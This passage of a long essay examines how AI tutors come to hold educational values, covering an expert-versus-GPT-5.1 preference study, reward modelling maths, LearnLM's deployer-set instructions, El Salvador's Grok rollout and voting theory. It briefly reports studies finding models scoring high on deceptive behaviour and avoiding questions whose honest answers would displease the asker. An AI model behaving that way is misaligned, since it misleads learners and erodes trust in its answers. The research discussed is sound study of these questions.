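The experts disagreed most about emotions, where none of the four principles met the standard for agreement. About 45% of the panel thought AI could improve the atmosphere in which people learn, while about 55% had fundamental worries about authenticity, manipulation or software's ability to deal with feelings. Of the 17 experts who answered in the third round, one wanted the AI to provide emotional support directly, eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the learner to a human, and eight thought both approaches important, depending on the context.

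GPT-5.1 ranked emotional matters highest of the eight areas, with scenarios from that area winning 60% of their comparisons. Autenrieth concludes that the model takes a coherent position where experts disagree, rather than staying neutral, and that it had to take some position because every reply to a frustrated learner either gives emotional support or doesn't.

The comparison between the experts and GPT-5.1 is weaker than it looks because only the experts could answer that it depends on the context, as eight of them did. GPT-5.1 had to choose A or B, so it could show indifference only by splitting its ten answers. It split them evenly in 9.9% of pairs.

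We also can't tell from the 60% whether GPT-5.1 would comfort a pupil or refer the pupil to a human. The emotional area includes attending to learners' well-being, but also arousing their curiosity, helping them get absorbed in a task and acknowledging what they perceive through their senses. A model could favour curiosity in every comparison and still refer every upset pupil to a teacher. The figure also combines scenarios that follow the principles with scenarios that contradict them. If the contradicting scenarios in this area were mild, they would have won more often than one about Western superiority and raised the average.

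GPT-5.1 did not generally favour what the experts disputed. The experts also failed to agree on any of the principles about preparing learners for advanced AI, yet scenarios from that area won only 41% of their comparisons, the lowest share of any area.

### From choices to teaching

The study tested one model, in German, with scenarios based on German ideas about education. Autenrieth planned to test Claude, Gemini and open models in early 2026, but no one appears to have published a replication on other models by December 2026.

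*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the closest comparison across models, had 20 models choose one of two questions and answer it. The models tended to choose questions from writers who sounded distressed, which loosely fits Autenrieth's result. But choosing to answer an upset person doesn't show whether the answer will be comforting, and a tutor can't choose which questions its pupils ask.

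Models can look worse on questionnaires about character. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes TeacherComp, a test that compared six OpenAI models with human norms on teachers' knowledge, skills, values and traits. The models scored higher than people on deceptive behaviour and on traits such as narcissism. These results don't contradict Autenrieth's, because the questionnaires and Autenrieth's scenarios measure different things. Neither is enough to describe a model's values as a teacher.

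Even a perfect record of a model's choices might not predict how it teaches. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models in much the same way and found them coherent. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged best. The models' work for outcomes they ranked highly beat their work for outcomes they ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work in 76.8% of comparisons. None of the tasks involved teaching, and a preference could affect what a tutor says without affecting how well it writes, but the experiment shows that coherent preferences don't necessarily influence other behaviour.

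Models' preferences may be less coherent than such tests suggest. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the comparisons when it answered without reasoning first, and in 58.6% when it reasoned first. The test is strict, because one small dip in how often the model chooses a better version counts as a failure. But it checks whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases, which a tutor meets in every conversation.

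Schools would learn more from studying how AI tutors behave than from asking them about their educational philosophy. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their decisions when outcomes were uncertain. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *Beyond Tools* (2025) cites a comparison of maths lesson plans written by ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which found that the plans favoured individual work over collaboration. Researchers could study comfort in a similar way by sending several tutors the same discouraged message at different points in a lesson and counting how often each one comforts the pupil, refers the pupil to someone else or continues the lesson.

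### How divided raters can produce a decided model

Preference training offers one explanation of how a model could take a firm position on something that divides people. Suppose raters compare two replies to a stuck pupil, a hint and the full answer, and 60% prefer the hint. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of preferring the hint depends on the difference, d, between the two replies' rewards:

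probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

For the probability to be 0.6, d must be ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. The difference in reward still reflects the disagreement at this point, since a small difference represents a small majority.

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy for this combined goal, the odds of a hint are

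odds after training = starting odds × e^(d ÷ penalty weight)

If the model starts out equally likely to give a hint or an answer, and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of a hint over an answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The trained tutor gives hints about 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred answers.

| Raters who prefer hints | Reward difference | Hints after training |
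|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% |

The general formula comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which reports that developers typically use penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. With a weight of 1, the tutor would give hints 60% of the time, matching the raters. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts so that developers can preserve more of the raters' disagreement.

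The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the split exactly and that training reaches the best policy, which real training may not do. The result also depends on how the model behaves before training. If it starts by giving answers 90% of the time, the same 60% majority brings it to giving hints about 86% of the time. Many developers lose the disagreement earlier because they record only the majority's verdict on each pair of replies, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

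If 60% of raters preferred a comforting reply, the same process could produce a tutor that almost always comforts, even if nobody decided that it should. Autenrieth thinks it plausible that raters' preference for supportive replies shaped GPT-5.1, but the study does not establish the cause. The model may instead have picked up its preferences from the many texts about humane, learner-centred education in its training data, or those preferences may have emerged as models grew larger. Comparing models trained with different raters and texts would help separate these explanations.

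Whatever the cause, a tutor with these preferences could help some pupils more than others. Autenrieth points out that open questions and exploration are more common in well-resourced schools. A pupil used to hearing "What do you notice?" may know how to respond, while one used to direct explanation may get less out of the same tutor.

### What to teach as controversial

A 15-year-old might also ask a tutor whether human activity has warmed the climate and whether the government should tax carbon emissions. People disagree about both, but Petrovic (2016) thinks disagreement is far too simple a test of whether an issue is controversial. By that test, a tutor would have to treat the shape of the Earth as an open question.

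Michael Hand, the philosopher who wanted to add rationality to the list of educational goods, proposes an *epistemic criterion*, which bases how to teach a question on the strength of the evidence and arguments. Tillson (2017) explains in *When to Teach for Belief* that if the answer is known, the criterion calls for *directive* teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false. If it isn't known, the teacher should help pupils understand the serious possibilities without trying to persuade them of any. A tutor following Hand would teach that humans have warmed the climate, but would probably treat the carbon tax as an open question, since people who accept the same science can reasonably weigh jobs, fairness and future harm differently.

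Other criteria can give different answers. The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy think teachers should sometimes ask whether a political question is live in public debate, which can vary by country. Tillson describes another view, that teachers should teach what science has shown and, on moral and political questions, what the community agrees on, such as that slavery is wrong. A developer who sells the same tutor in fifty countries would have to decide which community's agreement counts.

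Hand gives two arguments for his criterion, both based on the aim of making pupils rational. One is that if teachers stay neutral about claims that have decisive support, pupils will learn that evidence doesn't settle anything. Warnick and Smith reply that pupils might think the teacher wants them to work out the answer, as they do when a maths teacher sets a problem without solving it.

Hand also argues that teachers can persuade pupils of an unsettled claim only by irrational means, which amounts to indoctrination. Tillson disagrees, arguing that evidence can make it reasonable to hold a belief even when it is also reasonable to reject it. For example, a teacher could give a pupil good reasons for a carbon tax even though other people have good reasons to oppose one.

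Tillson defends a narrower version of the criterion that applies only to "momentous" claims, where being wrong or uninformed could do great harm. His example is the claim that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. A doctor who knew this and never told a patient who smoked would have done something wrong, even if the patient never asked. For the same reason, a tutor shouldn't leave a teenager to decide whether the evidence on smoking is convincing.

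Hand's definition of directive teaching depends on what the teacher intends, which makes it hard to apply to software. Tillson objects to it even for human teachers, because under it two teachers could behave identically and only one would be doing wrong. He looks instead at conduct, such as marking an answer incorrect, challenging one pupil's claim while letting another's pass, or saying "we believe". A school could search a tutor's transcripts for these without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

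GPT-5.1's choices fit the epistemic criterion fairly well. In Autenrieth's study, *false balance* (presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one) scored −6.28, just above the five lowest scores. Separating facts from opinions and marking scientific consensus scored +5.15. Autenrieth treats these choices as another case where the model took a side and the experts didn't. Of the 17 experts, five wanted an AI to pass on values actively, three preferred neutrality and nine considered both important.

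These results may not conflict. The experts were choosing between passing on values and staying neutral about them, while false balance usually concerns facts. It is consistent to want a tutor to stay neutral on carbon taxes and also to say that humans have warmed the climate.

A model that rejects false balance in a forced choice may still avoid telling pupils unwelcome facts. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably displease the person asking. The models also avoided questions that called for ethical judgements. A tutor has to answer whatever the pupil asks, but the same tendency could make its replies vague. Fisher and colleagues warn that even a factual reply can favour one side. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, stating the current share may sound like an endorsement of it.

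Any tutor that teaches some claims as settled will sometimes be wrong about which ones are settled. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, a reply to Hand, warns that teachers may mistake controversial moral standards for uncontroversial ones. An AI tutor could repeat this mistake in every school that uses it. Tillson would require a consensus among experts before anyone teaches a claim directively. That standard works for the causes of climate change, but it gives a tutor little guidance where experts are divided, as Autenrieth's experts were about values.

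Some alternatives make such mistakes less harmful. Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, where teachers say which view they find most reasonable, give their reasons and encourage pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Gregory, in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, proposes that teachers direct how pupils inquire and leave the conclusion to them. A tutor could do either when discussing carbon taxes, for example by asking the 15-year-old what evidence would change their mind and who would pay the tax. Neither approach helps when the tutor has to mark a test, because the tutor must then count an answer as right or wrong.

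A ministry could instead give the tutor a list of claims to treat as settled. It could use the list to make sure every pupil learns the causes of climate change, or to have the tutor teach only one answer to a question that its own voters are still arguing about.

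## Leaving the goals to whoever deploys the tutor

A company can train its model to follow such a list without agreeing with anything on it. It could also let the customers who deploy the tutor decide every other question about teaching, from how many hints a pupil gets to whether the tutor offers comfort. In this approach, called *delegation*, the company commits to no theory of teaching and trains the model to follow the deployer's.

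Suppose two schools use the same model with different system instructions. One school tells the tutor to solve a similar equation in full before the pupil tries 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The other tells it to ask for an attempt before giving any hint. Under delegation, each tutor behaves correctly in its own school, and the company has no opinion about which school teaches better.

### Training a model to follow the school's method

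Google took this approach in December 2024 with LearnLM, an early version of the model that later drafted messages to pupils in the British trial. The team had asked schools, software companies, non-profits and government agencies what they wanted from a tutoring model, and interviewed more than 20 of them. *LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) concludes that the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor is "prohibitively difficult to define", because ages, subjects, languages, cultures, products and philosophies vary so much. Good behaviour in one setting may contradict good behaviour in another, so the team thought the teacher or developer should specify it.

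Delegation also suited Google's customers. Companies that build tutors mostly wanted a model that would follow their instructions even when a student tried to get around them. They could train their own version of a model instead, but that is expensive, and they would have to do it again whenever a better model came out.

The team called its method *pedagogical instruction following*. It had four stages:

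1. The team collected example conversations. Each began with a different system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation, and the model learned to imitate the tutor's replies.
2. Human raters labelled the model's own replies by how well they followed the instruction at the start.
3. A reward model learned to predict those labels.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the tutor to earn high scores from the reward model.

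The instructions in the first stage had to be specific. If a conversation full of guiding questions begins with "be a good tutor", the instruction doesn't help the model predict the questions, so the model learns to ignore instructions. The team found reinforcement learning much more effective than imitation, because the raters noticed subtle differences in how replies followed an instruction over a long conversation.

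Raters in ordinary preference training choose the answer they like better. Here, a rater who believes in worked examples would still have to mark down a tutor that opened with one in the second school. In principle, this keeps the raters' own views about teaching out of the reward, but vague instructions can still leave room for them. The team distinguishes hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", from soft ones, such as "use a motivating tone", and a rater has to decide what counts as motivating. Even the hard constraint is somewhat vague, because researchers disagree about what counts as revealing the answer.

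Google mixed these conversations into Gemini's general training so that the model would keep its other abilities. The model therefore learned to teach when instructed to and to behave like an ordinary chatbot otherwise. Gemini also gives a system instruction precedence over anything the user types later. If the school tells it to withhold answers and a pupil types "just tell me", the model should still withhold them.

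### What the experts preferred

To test LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a learner persona, a goal, study material and a system instruction. Experienced tutors with advanced degrees played the learners. Each tutor played the same scenario with LearnLM and a rival model, without knowing which was which, in conversations of at least ten messages. Other experts then compared the two conversations on a seven-point scale. They made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations.

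The experts preferred LearnLM by 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages are average strengths of preference, not shares of experts. The companies have since replaced all of these models, but the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is still informative because Google built LearnLM on it, so the extra training probably accounts for most of the difference.

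Adults played the learners, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone learned more. It also relied on some of the judgement that delegation was meant to avoid. Reviewers needed an idea of good tutoring to decide which tutor "demonstrated better tutoring" overall, and Google's team had checked the scenarios against its own teaching principles. A harder test would use instructions that the reviewers consider bad teaching, because a school with an unpopular method also needs a model that follows its instructions.

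### Who holds the switch

Some of LearnLM's improvements went into Gemini 2.0, and in May 2025 Google announced that it had built LearnLM into Gemini 2.5. A developer who wants a tutor can now write a system instruction for an ordinary Gemini model. Learners can turn on Guided Learning, a mode Google added to the Gemini app in August 2025 that works through a problem with questions and small steps. Google itself had to choose how Guided Learning teaches, rather than leaving that to a developer.

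OpenAI had added a similar study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. Anthropic gave universities a learning mode for its chatbot Claude in April 2025 and opened it to all users that August. In all three, the company decides how the tutor teaches and the learner decides whether to use it. OpenAI wrote study mode as a system instruction, with help from teachers and learning researchers. At launch, neither parents nor schools could stop students from turning it off.

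| Design | Who chooses the way of teaching | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode, Guided Learning, learning mode | The company | The learner |
| School tutor with its own system instruction | The school or its supplier | The school |
| Sliders for teachers | The teacher, from a fixed set of moves | The teacher |

Giving learners a switch to turn off hints suits a carpenter who needs the length of a brace and doesn't want to study triangles. It does less for a 14-year-old working at ten at night, who can turn off the hints with one tap. The switch is as easy to press as the button that the chess students kept pressing even though they knew it was bad for them.

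A school-managed version takes the decision away from the learner. OpenAI's *The next phase of education for countries* describes one in Estonia, where the education ministry leads a national programme that adapts ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, to local schools. The programme reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. But a ministry or school can set rules only for the product it manages, and a pupil can open another one at home.

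Teachers could also adjust the tutor themselves, without writing instructions. Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, built sliders for this using *activation steering*. Before a language model chooses each word, it turns the conversation into long lists of numbers. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that goes with a certain behaviour and add it while the model writes:

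new state = old state + strength × direction

Fawzi and colleagues left the model itself unchanged and found a direction for each of seven tutor moves, which range from "Go on" to stating the answer. For each move, the model generated replies and a second model labelled them. Training then adjusted the direction until replies that made the intended move became more likely than replies that made a different one.

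A teacher can combine moves because the program can add their directions together. A slider at 100% has a strength of 1.5, so if a teacher sets hints to 60% and feedback to 20%, the program adds 0.9 times the hint direction and 0.3 times the feedback direction.

Thirty teachers with experience of primary maths tried the sliders on a simulated student, and 22 of them (73.3%) preferred the conversation they had steered to one with every slider at zero. But the teachers had adjusted and regenerated the steered conversation until they were satisfied with it, so they may well have preferred it even if the sliders did very little. The study is better evidence that teachers understood the controls and found them usable, as they said in a questionnaire afterwards.

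The sliders also limit what a teacher can ask for, because they cover only six moves: broad guidance, narrow guidance, hints, direct explanation, feedback and reflective questions. None is for encouraging a pupil or setting the next problem as independent work, which were also missing from Macina and colleagues' reward. A teacher can request either in a system instruction, but Fawzi and colleagues describe such prompts as fragile when students push against them. So a teacher who wants more than the six moves may have to accept less reliable control.

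### El Salvador's AI tutors

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced that it would put its chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools within two years, reaching over a million students (xAI, 2025). The company promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring that adjusts to each student's pace, preferences and level. It said it would develop the system with the government, and that the work would also produce new methods and datasets. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation".

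The school reform is older than this agreement. It began with ten schools in 2024 and has reached 1,000, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that the AI tools are being developed with two education companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, as well as Grok.

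It is unclear which of the three products taught the pupils in the pilot that made the programme famous. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that on 30 August 2026 Musk wrote "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador", and that Bukele promised great news within a week. The pilot's results came out days later, so readers could easily have credited Grok with them, although another product may have done much of the tutoring.

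The pilot tested 1,198 students from 171 schools, about seven per school, in reading, mathematics and science. They took PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test that lets individual schools compare themselves with other countries. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that their results were comparable with the German and Swedish averages.

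Those results can't show what the tutors contributed. The government had picked schools with suitable buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) reports that Bukele accepts that this selection affects the results. He also says the tutors alone don't explain them, because the schools got teacher training and other support at the same time. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising* (2026) reports that teacher attendance in the pilot schools rose from 76% to 97%, and pupils whose teacher turns up more often would probably learn more even without the tutors. To isolate the tutors' effect, the government would need to compare these schools with similar ones that got everything else. It has instead expanded the programme to more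 than 1,000 schools and plans to cover the whole public system within 18 months.

The education ministry sets the official content. *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration* reports that the minister, Karla Trigueros, is replacing "outdated curricula" and distributing six million new textbooks. The ministry also runs AprendES, a programme for grades 2 to 11 that the World Bank approved in March 2026. The World Bank (2026) says the programme is meant to teach basic skills that will help students find more productive jobs. This is Labaree's goal of social efficiency, and the World Bank, which is paying for part of the reform, helps choose it.

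A curriculum determines which topics a tutor covers, but not most of what it says about them. A 15-year-old in El Salvador might ask whether the government was right to use emergency powers to jail tens of thousands of people since 2022. xAI's announcement doesn't specify who approves Grok's answers, or who decides if the company and the ministry disagree about one. Asia Education Review's *Elon Musk Brings Grok AI Chatbot To Public Schools In El Salvador* (2025) notes that Grok has a history of spreading conspiracy theories, so some people would worry more about the company. Others would worry more about a government that can write instructions for a tutor in every public school.

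### Microsoft's promises to American schools

Microsoft's recent commitments mainly limit what the company itself may do. On 2 December 2026 it published a plain-language guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what educators can control. The binding promises date from September, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. They are in a rider, a set of extra terms that a school district can add to its existing contract. The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union, wrote the rider.

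The rider has ten principles. Microsoft may not train AI models on data from students or educators, and may not offer companion chatbots "designed to foster emotional attachment". It must report a data breach within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Anthropic has since adopted the same standards.

These terms bind Microsoft only in districts that add them. By December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest. The union is also not wholly independent of the companies, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to fund an academy where it trains teachers to use AI.

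Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did too little about students' learning and well-being. Whether that is fair depends on what the standards are for. A ban on training with pupils' data addresses a parent's objection to a company profiting from her child's homework, but not the concern that the tutor is doing the homework. Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that AI can hold students back when schools use it casually and without teacher oversight. But the company leaves that oversight to the schools. A district that signs the rider still has to decide when the tutor should give a pupil the answer.

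### The case for delegation

The argument from *local knowledge* is the closest to Google's reasons. A teacher knows things that a company serving fifty countries doesn't, such as that tonight's worksheet counts towards the final grade, that the class hasn't covered brackets yet, or that one pupil types with an eye tracker. When the same hint is teaching in one classroom and cheating in another, the company can't write one rule that is right for both.

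The strength of this argument depends on who the deployer is. A maths teacher has this local knowledge, a head teacher has some of it, and a ministry that configures a tutor for 1,000 schools may have very little. The argument therefore supports leaving many decisions to teachers rather than having a national deployer make them all. Teachers would also need time to make those decisions, and they would have to know what to ask for.

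*Accountability* is a stronger reason to delegate to public bodies than to individual teachers. Voters can remove a school board, and parents can complain to a head teacher, but neither can vote out the company staff who decided how a model should respond to a frustrated child. A school board is also a better place than a company for the public argument that Gutmann wants.

People can hold a deployer accountable only if they can see what it chose. A parent can read a textbook but usually can't see the tutor's system instructions. A district could publish them, with a few sample conversations for those who don't want to read pages of rules. Some pupils would then study the instructions for ways to get answers out of the tutor, but a tutor that depends on pupils not knowing its rules won't work for long.

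*Diversity between schools* follows Mill's warning that state education makes everyone alike. If one school has its tutor give worked examples and another has it ask questions, a bad choice harms fewer children, and researchers can compare the two. Families who dislike one approach may be able to find another. Delegation produces this variety only if there are many deployers. El Salvador's plan to put one programme in every public school would make the country different from its neighbours but leave Salvadoran families little choice between schools.

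### Does delegation only move the question?

A critic can object that Google recognized a hard question and left it to someone else. If a team of AI researchers and education specialists couldn't define good tutoring, a teacher with little spare time is unlikely to.

But the teacher has an easier task. Google struggled because one definition had to cover many subjects, ages and cultures, while the teacher needs only a definition that works for 30 pupils learning algebra this term. Moving a decision can also be an improvement in itself if the new decision-maker has more right to make it. For example, parents who leave a child with a grandmother have settled who will choose the child's dinner without choosing it themselves.

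Leaving the goals to the deployer handles differences between settings better than disagreement within one. In a single class, one family may want exam drill and another may want puzzles, while the teacher wants both and has only an hour. Google can avoid that dispute by delegating to the school, but the school has nobody obvious to pass the decision to. Even if it lets each family choose, it still has to decide what the class does together.

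### Deployers who don't speak for learners

The people who deploy a tutor are rarely the people it teaches. Children don't vote for the school board or sign the contract. Even an elected board doesn't always make the decision, as the block on AI in Los Angeles showed. A deployer's aims, such as higher scores before an election or fewer awkward questions about the government, may also conflict with a learner's interests.

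Training a model to obey its deployer makes this worse in one way. The training that makes a tutor refuse a pupil who says "just tell me the answer" also makes it refuse a pupil who asks for the other side of a political argument, if the deployer has told it to present only one. The tutor is following instructions in both cases, so somebody has to judge that the first instruction is legitimate and the second isn't.

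For this reason, any defensible version of delegation includes limits that no deployer may cross. Gutmann's two limits on majorities, nonrepression and nondiscrimination, are a good start. For a tutor, nondiscrimination would also rule out giving girls or a religious minority worse lessons. Because of its position, a tutor also shouldn't deceive pupils in ways that harm them, for example by posing as a human, and it should direct a pupil in danger to a person who can help, whatever the school has instructed.

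The case is harder when a religious school tells its tutor to teach from the school's faith and not to discuss other religions. The human-rights covenant lets parents secure religious education in line with their own convictions, but nonrepression seems to forbid the school's instruction. One compromise lets the tutor decline the subject but requires it to say openly that it is declining. The pupil then knows there is something to look up, which would not be so if the tutor said that no serious person disagrees with the school. The compromise works less well for a pupil who has no library, no other teacher and no internet access except through the tutor.

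The company does commit to something by setting these limits. The LearnLM team wanted to avoid "any particular definition of pedagogy", and a company can do that while refusing to help deceive children, because a ban on deception allows both worked examples and guiding questions. The limits concern how anyone may treat a learner, and most theories of teaching fit within them.

Enforcement is more doubtful. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already ranks some of the company's rules above developers' instructions, and those above users'. But a company with a national contract has a reason not to examine its customer's instructions closely. If it refuses one, some citizens will object that a foreign firm is overruling their elected government. The company can reply that declining to build a propaganda tutor leaves the government free to teach as it likes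 by other means. Courts or a regulator could enforce the same limits with more legitimacy in countries where they are independent of the government that deploys the tutor.

### Defaults and commercial aims

No system instruction covers everything. A school might write "ask for an attempt first" and "stay on mathematics", but the tutor still has to decide how much to praise, how long to continue, what to do when a pupil cries and whether "is it 12?" counts as an attempt. The model makes these decisions using habits from its training, and GPT-5.1's consistent choices about emotional matters suggest that those habits can be strong. The school may therefore believe that it chose its tutor's approach, even though it chose only two rules and the company's training supplied the rest.

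A deployer can override any default it notices, so the remedy is to make defaults easier to notice. When a school sets up a tutor, the company could ask about the choices that divide teachers most: whether to comfort or refer an upset pupil, when to show a full solution, and whether to correct spelling outside spelling lessons. It could also publish what the tutor does if the school leaves a question blank. This would cover the disputes somebody has already identified, but whoever writes the questionnaire would still influence the result, as Fawzi and colleagues did when they chose which six sliders teachers would get.

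The company also keeps its commercial aims when a school sets the tutor's goals, because the school can control the teaching without controlling the price, the data or what else comes with the product. El Salvador got Grok for free, according to an interview that Musk shared, and xAI expects datasets from the project. That could be a fair exchange, but pupils and parents didn't negotiate it. Google, the leading supplier of classroom technology in the United States, could threaten to withdraw its search engine from schools that refused its AI. According to Keierleber, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators in December to investigate.

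Defenders of delegation can answer that schools have always bought books and software from for-profit companies and used contracts to protect themselves. The union's rider already covers data and companion chatbots. A district could add terms against designs that prolong use, and ask for the right to inspect how the tutor behaves before each update.

A contract protects a school only if the school can switch to another company, and a district that depends on one company for search, email and tutoring may not be able to. Written instructions make switching a little easier. A school can copy its system instruction into another company's model in an afternoon, but it couldn't transfer sliders built into the first model. It would still have to test the new tutor from the beginning, because the second model would behave differently in situations the instructions don't cover.

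## Combining goals that people do not share

A school that can switch to another company's tutor still has to decide what instructions to give it. Suppose the school wants one rule for pupils who ask at ten at night for the answer to an equation like 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The tutor could give the answer, give hints, or stop and leave the equation for the teacher. The pupil, the parent and the teacher want different things, and each has some claim to a say, but none can simply overrule the others.

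Gabriel thinks that discovering the true moral theory wouldn't settle a disagreement like this. Reasonable people would still doubt the theory, and anyone who built it into a machine would be imposing it on them. He considers three ways to choose principles fairly. People can look for principles they already share, ask what they would agree on if they didn't know their own place in society, or add up their separate views, for example by voting.

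### Principles that everyone already accepts

Gabriel's main candidate for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus is human rights, which thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions defend for different reasons. He also cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics that found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

The pupil, parent and teacher could quickly agree that the tutor mustn't teach false algebra, mock the pupil or sell the conversation. But the tutor could give the answer, give hints or stop for the night without breaking any of those prohibitions. Gabriel sees this as a general trade-off, in which positive goals give more guidance than prohibitions but win less support.

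The pupil, parent and teacher could add a positive goal, such as "help the pupil learn". The pupil might count reading a finished solution as learning, while the teacher might not. Gabriel worries that shared words like "fairness" can hide such disagreements. A school could check for them by showing all three the same ten conversations and asking which replies they would accept. It would also have to ask again later, because Gabriel wants people to keep endorsing a principle after they have seen it in practice. A parent who accepts "hints before answers" in September may reject it in November if the hints have left their child in tears.

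### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about society but not their own place in it or their own moral beliefs, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel suggests that people choosing principles for AI this way would want it to be safe and to leave room for human control. More tentatively, he thinks they might want it to benefit the worst-off most.

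Someone might have to choose the homework rule without knowing whether they will be the pupil, the tired parent, or the teacher who has to mark thirty copied worksheets. As the pupil, they might type with an eye tracker or have nobody at home who knows algebra. Giving the answer on request would fail pupils who need to learn the method, and endless hints would fail the pupil who types slowly. A cautious chooser might settle on two hints, then a worked solution to a similar equation, and a note to the teacher about where the pupil got stuck.

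Another chooser could reasonably give more weight to sleep. People behind the veil also have to decide how much weight to give the risk of ending up worst off. Rawls thought they would give it a lot, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would choose whatever was best on average. Nobody can actually forget who they are, so someone has to imagine what people behind the veil would choose, and in a school that will usually be an adult.

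### A vote that goes round in a circle

The school could hold a vote. The pupil wants the answer so that they can finish, but would rather have hints than no help. The teacher wants the tutor to give hints, but would rather see a blank space than a copied answer. The parent wants the child in bed and thinks that, if the tutor has to help, a quick answer is better than half an hour of hints.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
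|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Answer | Hints | Stop |
| Teacher | Hints | Stop | Answer |
| Parent | Stop | Answer | Hints |

The pupil and parent prefer the answer to hints, the pupil and teacher prefer hints to stopping, and the teacher and parent prefer stopping to the answer. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although every voter has a consistent ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

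The school could vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If the first vote is between the answer and hints, the answer wins and then loses to stopping. If it is between hints and stopping, hints win and then lose to the answer. If it is between stopping and the answer, stopping wins and then loses to hints. The option left out of the first vote always wins the second, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

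Preference training also has trouble with cycles because it usually gives each reply a single score, and no three scores can put the answer above hints, hints above stopping, and stopping above the answer. If equal numbers of raters held the three rankings that produce this cycle, the best-fitting reward model would give all three replies the same score. Training on those scores would not change which reply the tutor tends to give.

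Cycles are uncommon in small groups. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways between them, and only 12 of these, about 6%, produce a cycle. This one arises because the voters are judging different things. If all three cared only about how much help the tutor gives, nobody would put hints last, since hints lie between giving the answer and giving nothing. The parent would rank stopping first, hints second and the answer third, and hints would beat both alternatives. The parent puts hints last only because they take longest, and the parent is concerned about bedtime rather than how much help the tutor gives.

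### What Arrow's theorem adds

A school might hope to escape the cycle with a cleverer voting rule. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that cleverness has limits. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into one group ranking without cycles. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
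- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs fails because some combinations of rankings, like the one above, produce a cycle. A points system avoids cycles but breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, so that all three options get three points. If the parent moves the answer above stopping, the answer gets four points, hints three and stopping two. The answer was tied with hints and now beats it, although nobody has changed how they rank those two options.

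Always following the teacher's ranking would satisfy the other three conditions. Arrow would call the teacher a dictator, but his theorem is about the logic of combining rankings and doesn't settle whether the teacher should have the last word. Voting is still useful, since many votes produce a clear winner and a vote between two options can't cycle. But the theorem means that every rule for combining rankings can fail in some way, so a school has to decide which kind of failure it is most willing to accept.

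### Ways out

**Strength of preference.** Rankings leave out how much people care. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, discuss combining numerical scores with a *welfare function*, a formula that turns each person's score for an option into one group score. Suppose the pupil, teacher and parent score the options out of ten, in line with their rankings:

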